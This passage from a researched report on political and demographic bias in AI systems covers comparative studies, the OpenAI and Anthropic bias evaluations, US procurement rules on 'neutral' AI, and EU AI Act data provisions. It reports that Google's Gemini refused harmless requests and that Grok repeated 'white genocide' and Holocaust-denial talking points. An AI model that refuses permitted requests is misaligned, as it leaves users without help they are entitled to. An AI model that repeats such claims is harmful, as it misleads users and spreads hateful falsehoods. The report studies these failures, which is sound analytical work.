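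Models from American companies, answering in English, were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human-rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese were. The Chinese models were generally more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures associated with equality and environmental causes, and xAI's Grok to those associated with national sovereignty and central authority.

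Buyl and colleagues say that they did not try to identify the causes of these differences, and their design cannot separate the influence of staff from other influences:

- Language: the same model gave different assessments in different languages, although the same people had built it. Comparing American models in English with Chinese models in Chinese changes both the language and the developer.
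- Data: companies choose different texts for training, and they can do so for cost or quality rather than politics.
- Law: government censorship can affect a model's answers, whatever its developers privately think.
- Business: Baidu's model favoured China and Russia more than Alibaba's did. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu was aiming at Chinese customers and Alibaba at an international market.

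Comparing American models in English removes the differences in language and country, so the contrast between Gemini and Grok suggests that companies' choices matter. But those choices may reflect the wishes of owners or customers more than the views of the engineers. The researchers did not measure what staff at any company believed. They also found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to xAI's than to Google's. Explaining this by the developers' politics would require evidence that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI held similar views.

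Another weakness of the method is that each model rated its own text, so a Chinese and an American model could write equally warm descriptions of the same politician and rate them differently. The companies have since replaced the models in the study, so the rankings may no longer hold.

Even comparing a model before and after its later training would not show whether a company's decisions came from the staff's opinions, a manager's instructions or the law. To isolate the staff's influence, a company would have to give different teams the same data, instructions and rules, as Cowgill and colleagues did with individual engineers.

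### Why the interviews and the experiment disagree

De Souza Santos's participants said that diversity helped them find bias, but Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased programs. The simplest explanation is that the participants were wrong. People who have worked hard on a project may sincerely believe that their team made it fairer, and the interviews included no independent measure of whether it did.

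But the two studies also looked at different work. Cowgill's engineers received a fixed dataset and a fixed goal, so an engineer who suspected that women were missing could adjust the program but could not add women to the data. The interviewees could change both the data and the design, and their best examples, such as adding people with vitiligo to a dataset, are changes of this kind. Cowgill's results suggest that such changes could be valuable, since better data reduced bias most.

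The relevance of personal experience also differed. A deaf developer knows things about using sign language that a hearing developer may not. But a woman has no obvious advantage over a man in working out, from a table of ages, jobs and maths scores, which women the sample left out. Standpoint theory therefore gives little reason to expect female engineers to do better at Cowgill's task.

Finally, the engineers worked alone, whereas the interviews were about teams. A woman in a team can improve a male colleague's program by pointing out a mistake, even if her own programs are no less biased than his. Comparing individual engineers or averaging their predictions afterwards cannot detect this effect, because none of them changed their work in response to anyone else.

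A better test would randomly assign developers to mixed or uniform teams and let each team choose the data, the label and the design. Researchers could then measure how much the finished systems' results differ between groups. They could also give some uniform teams a budget to consult outside testers from the affected groups, to find out whether any benefit of mixed teams comes from having members of those groups on staff or simply from consulting them.

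## Attempts to build neutral systems and to require them by law

Companies and governments have already tried to make AI systems neutral. Their attempts show what they meant by "neutral" when they had to build it into a product or write it into a contract. Because the attempts had no comparison group, they cannot show how well an approach works in general.

### Google's image generator

In early February 2024, Google let its Gemini chatbot create pictures, including pictures of people. Users soon complained that it drew Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and seemed to refuse to draw white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024). Morris reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (2024) that critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke". About three weeks after the launch, Google stopped Gemini from generating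 pictures of people.

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google has users all over the world, and someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to be the same ethnicity. The company had therefore tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but had not allowed for prompts where a range would be wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan did not explain how the tuning worked. Google may have retrained the model, or it may have added instructions to users' prompts, as OpenAI did with DALL-E 2.

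Google could vary the appearance of a person walking a dog without getting any fact wrong, because the request doesn't specify a population. But a request for a German soldier in 1943 refers to a group that was nearly all white. In the terms used earlier for data, Google made Gemini's pictures more balanced but less representative of the people the user had asked about. The refusals broke a different kind of neutrality, because a neutral procedure would treat requests for a white family and a Black family the same way.

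Better historical knowledge would have prevented the pictures of Black Nazis, but it can't settle every case. If a user asks for a picture of four American chief executives, Gemini could draw mostly white men, matching the people who currently hold such jobs, or a more varied group. Neither picture contains a factual mistake, so Google has to choose between them on other grounds.

### Eight ways to approximate political neutrality

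Text is harder to judge than pictures of soldiers, because people often disagree about what an accurate answer would be. Fisher and colleagues think complete political neutrality is impossible for both philosophical and technical reasons. The technical reasons include slanted training text and raters. They also point out that chatbots answer the same question differently at different times, so a model that is neutral on average could still give a particular user a slanted answer.

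Following Raz's view that neutrality comes in degrees, they propose eight techniques for getting closer to it:

| Level | Technique | What it involves | A drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | Declining to answer | The user gets no help |
| One answer | Avoidance | Giving related facts without answering | The choice of facts can hint at a view |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | Presenting every reasonable view | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
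| One answer | Output transparency | Labelling a slanted answer as slanted | The answer can still mislead |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | Treating all users and similar topics alike | Answers can't be tailored to the user |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | Matching each user's own slant | Users see fewer opposing views |
| One system | System transparency | Publishing the system's known slants | The slants remain |
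| All available systems | Neutrality through diversity | Offering systems with different slants | Companies rarely reveal their systems' slants |

Fisher and colleagues rate each technique on whether it is useful, safe, clear, fair to all viewpoints and respectful of the user's choices. None meets all five criteria. Uniform neutrality comes closest and fails only on user choice. They also include its opposite, reflective neutrality, in which the system agrees with everybody, although this seems to abandon neutrality rather than approximate it.

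To see how much the choice of technique matters, suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the government should raise the minimum wage:

- Under refusal, the chatbot says that it doesn't answer political questions. Supporters and opponents of a rise get the same treatment, but a user who wanted to understand the issue learns nothing. If the campaign against a rise has more money for advertising, the chatbot's silence may help that side.
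- Under reasonable pluralism, it explains that a rise would increase many low earners' pay but might lead some employers to hire fewer people. The developer still has to decide whether to include the view that there should be no minimum wage at all. If research points strongly to one conclusion about jobs, giving both sides equal space will mislead the user.
- Under output transparency, it says yes and adds that its answer puts low earners' pay ahead of employers' costs. The user can take this slant into account. But Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that biased models can influence people's political decisions even when they know about the bias.

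A developer could use a fixed decision tree to choose a technique for each question. Fisher and colleagues admit that such a tree is hard to apply to questions like whether human activity causes climate change. The developer has to classify the question as factual or contested, and people who reject the scientific evidence will object to calling it factual.

The same difficulty affected their test of ten language models, now several generations old. They decided in advance which kind of answer each question should get. On political opinions, they wanted the models to present several views or disclose a slant. GPT-4o presented several views 99.3% of the time, while the Chinese model R1 took a side without disclosing it in about 21% of its answers.

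The researchers, however, wanted direct answers to questions about the rights in the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views on 69% of these questions and avoided another 17%, so it scored badly for behavior that counted as correct on other topics. The standard is defensible, but someone who thinks some of those rights are open to debate would score the models differently. The scores are also rough, because GPT-4o classified all the answers, including its own, and its classifications matched those of human checkers 75% of the time.

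### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure political bias

In autumn 2025, OpenAI published its own test of political bias in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), and Anthropic published its own in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500, on 100 topics | 1,350 pairs, on 150 topics |
| Variation within a topic | Five versions, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative | Two versions, from opposing sides |
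| What the grader scores | Each answer separately | The two answers as a pair |
| Grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Models tested | Four of its own | Two of its own and four competitors |

OpenAI's grader gives each answer a score from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. It checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without a good reason. The worst scores for two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, were 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. The models did well on neutral questions but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, especially those written from a liberal point of view. Even the sample answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above 0.

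OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users showed any political bias. That figure covers all responses, including recipes and computer code. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, up to 1% of the political responses could still be biased.

Anthropic's grader compares a model's answers to two matching requests, such as one to defend the Democrats' healthcare policies and one to defend the Republicans'. The pair counts as even-handed if the answers are similarly detailed, helpful and well supported. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% and 94%. GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%.

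The two companies' definitions can lead to opposite verdicts. A chatbot might write a liberal user a furious attack on conservatives, and a conservative user an equally furious and well-argued attack on liberals. Anthropic could give it full marks for even-handedness because the answers match, but OpenAI would mark both down for amplifying the user's view and covering only one side.

Anthropic separately records whether answers acknowledge opposing views, and these rates are much lower. Opus 4.1 had the highest, at 46%. The rates are probably low partly because many prompts asked for one-sided writing, such as a persuasive essay.

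The comparison between companies was not quite fair to OpenAI. Anthropic gave its own models a system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation) telling them to be even-handed, but it ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect the results, and it published its prompts and grading instructions so that others can repeat the test.

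Both companies also used their own models as graders, and a slanted grader might fail to detect a slant like its own. Anthropic checked this by having GPT-5 grade some of the answers. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement in a similar exercise with human graders. The high agreement makes it unlikely that Claude simply favoured its own company's models. But two models trained on similar web text could share a political slant, and so agree while both being wrong.

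The graders seem to have differed because they applied different standards of even-handedness. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that they differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one merely remarked that the issue was complex, or when one side got a noticeably more persuasive case. Claude counted such pairs as uneven. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on how strict the grader was.

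The companies had a commercial interest in the results. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic was publicising its political neutrality while the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against "woke AI". Harrison (2025) describes an independent study in which Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors asked users instead. Both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in popular language models' answers on contentious topics.

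Perceptions are an imperfect measure of bias, since an accurate answer may look slanted to people whose party rejects the facts. But Democrats saw the slant too, which makes the finding harder to dismiss as a partisan complaint. The study also found that prompting could move many models towards a more neutral stance, which more users trusted. Developers can therefore reduce a perceived slant without changing the training data or the team. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since replaced the models in all these tests, so the methods now matter more than the rankings.

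### The American order against "woke AI"

President Trump signed an order in July 2025 that made neutrality a condition of selling language models to the US government. He said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

The White House's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) allows agencies to buy only models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully, putting accuracy and objectivity first, and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means models must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily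 find out about them. One reason the order gives for these rules is that an unnamed model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders, which closely matches the complaints about Gemini.

The ban on intentional judgements requires what Rawls called neutrality of aim. A developer would not break that part of the rule if its model leaned left only because of the web text it learned from. Officials would struggle to enforce it, because they can't easily tell a deliberate slant from an accidental one.

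The exception for judgements that users can find out about resembles system transparency on Fisher's list. The order tells officials to let companies meet this requirement by disclosing documents such as a model's system prompt or test results. A company that discloses its model's slant could then argue that the model complies.

The order's wording is hard to call neutral, since DEI is the only ideology it names. It defines DEI to include the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, as well as discrimination and the distortion of facts about race or sex. Defenders could reply that the words "such as" make DEI only an example and that the rule applies equally to right-wing dogmas. But a company that wants to keep its government contracts might decide it is safest to stop its model from discussing systemic racism, even as one view among several.

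Supporters have a reasonable case for some rule of this kind. Governments use language models to write to the public and summarise reports, and taxpayers of every party pay for them. The order also leaves companies free to sell any model to private customers, though this may matter less in practice because a company might not want to maintain two versions. Government Executive (2025) pointed out that the government buys so much that its rules could affect the whole industry. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal policy institute, argued that the order would encourage censorship and make AI less reliable.

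### From the order to contracts

In December 2025, Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office, told agencies how to apply the order in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The memo restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask each seller for four things:

- a policy on acceptable use;
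- a summary of the model, the system or its data;
- guidance for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

They may also ask for information such as system prompts, the results of the company's own bias tests, and any changes it made to comply with foreign regulations. The memo does not specify which bias test to use or what result counts as passing. A company could choose the definition of bias that suited its model, as the example of the two furious essays shows. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

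Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which campaigns for stronger AI safeguards, supports the aim of nonpartisan government AI but criticises the memo in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026). She objects that it lets companies assess their own systems instead of requiring independent tests. She also objects that agencies need only change existing contracts "to the extent practicable", although most of the leading developers already had contracts.

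Hickok's main example is Grok. A coalition that included Hickok's organisation had warned the budget office that Grok had repeated claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and talking points used by Holocaust deniers. As of March 2026, Hickok wrote, the administration was still expanding its use of Grok, including on a Defense Department platform open to more than three million people. Hickok's organisation had taken a side in this dispute, but even enforcement is still a real test of the policy, because the rule will not be neutral if agencies enforce it against only some companies, however carefully officials have worded it.

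The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, spent most of 2026 turning the principles into a standard contract clause. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to a revised draft, Will reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

The final version, which took effect on 19 October, drops most mentions of the "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on building in partisan or ideological judgements. According to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), a company must now make "reasonable efforts" to have its model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. It must also tell the government within seven days about any change that materially increases bias. The government can run its own automated tests, including for "unsolicited ideological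 content", and suspend a model at any time.

Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) collects reactions to the change. Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, said the change reflected how "unworkable" the original requirement was, technically and contractually. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant, and worried that officials could use the phrase to reject companies whose models gave answers they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter clause still left some room for political pressure, but less than the drafts had.

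On 20 October, a day after the GSA's clause took effect, the Defense Department took a different approach and sent its buyers contract templates for enforcing the principles. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that compliance with the White House's directives is mandatory but that each part of the department can adapt the wording to its own purchases. The order was therefore still in force in late 2026, but a company could face different contract terms on neutrality depending on which agency was buying.

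### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, doesn't require neutral data or neutral developers. Its main rules on data, in Article 10, apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose applicants. The training data for these systems must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose, and as complete and free of errors as possible. A chatbot's political slant usually falls outside Article 10, because most chatbot conversations are not a high-risk use.

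Tying representativeness to a purpose makes it clearer whom the data should represent than a general demand for representative data does. The clinic's skin photographs discussed earlier might be good enough for a product used in its own city but not for one sold to a hospital whose patients have a different mix of skin colours. The word "sufficiently" also leaves room for judgement, so developers don't have to match each group's share of the population exactly. This is sensible because an exact match often didn't give the highest accuracy in the training experiments.

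Representative data can still contain label bias, as the health-risk algorithm's cost records did. Article 10 partly addresses this by requiring developers to state what they assume the data measures and to examine it for biases that could lead to discrimination. A developer who wrote down that medical costs stood for medical need might still not see the problem, but an outside reviewer could question the assumption.

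The Act treats teams differently from data. Article 95 mentions inclusive and diverse development teams only as a goal of voluntary codes of conduct. A company whose engineers are all men breaks no rule in the Act if its system meets the other requirements. This difference fits the evidence reasonably well. Researchers have repeatedly changed a system's errors by changing its data, while the one large experiment on engineers found no difference in bias between demographic groups.

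### Using sensitive data to find bias

A company needs data on applicants' ethnicity, or a proxy for it, to find out whether a hiring program rejects more good applicants from one ethnic group than from others. But European privacy law tightly restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin, health and political opinions, because such data can help people discriminate.

The original AI Act allowed developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive personal data when they needed it to find and correct bias. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended this exception to the developers and users of all AI systems and models, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Commission had also wanted to lower the legal test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The EU's data protection bodies recommended keeping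 the stricter test, as the National Law Review reported, and legislators did so.

The law firm DLA Piper explains that the developer of a high-risk system may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. In the hiring example, the company could use invented applicants to test whether the program treats two otherwise identical CVs differently. But that test would not show how many good applicants from each group the program actually rejects, so the company would have a strong argument for using real records.

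The same amendment postponed the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, gives the delays as 16 and 12 months respectively. Until those dates, developers don't have to comply with Article 10, so nobody can yet measure whether it narrows the gaps between groups.
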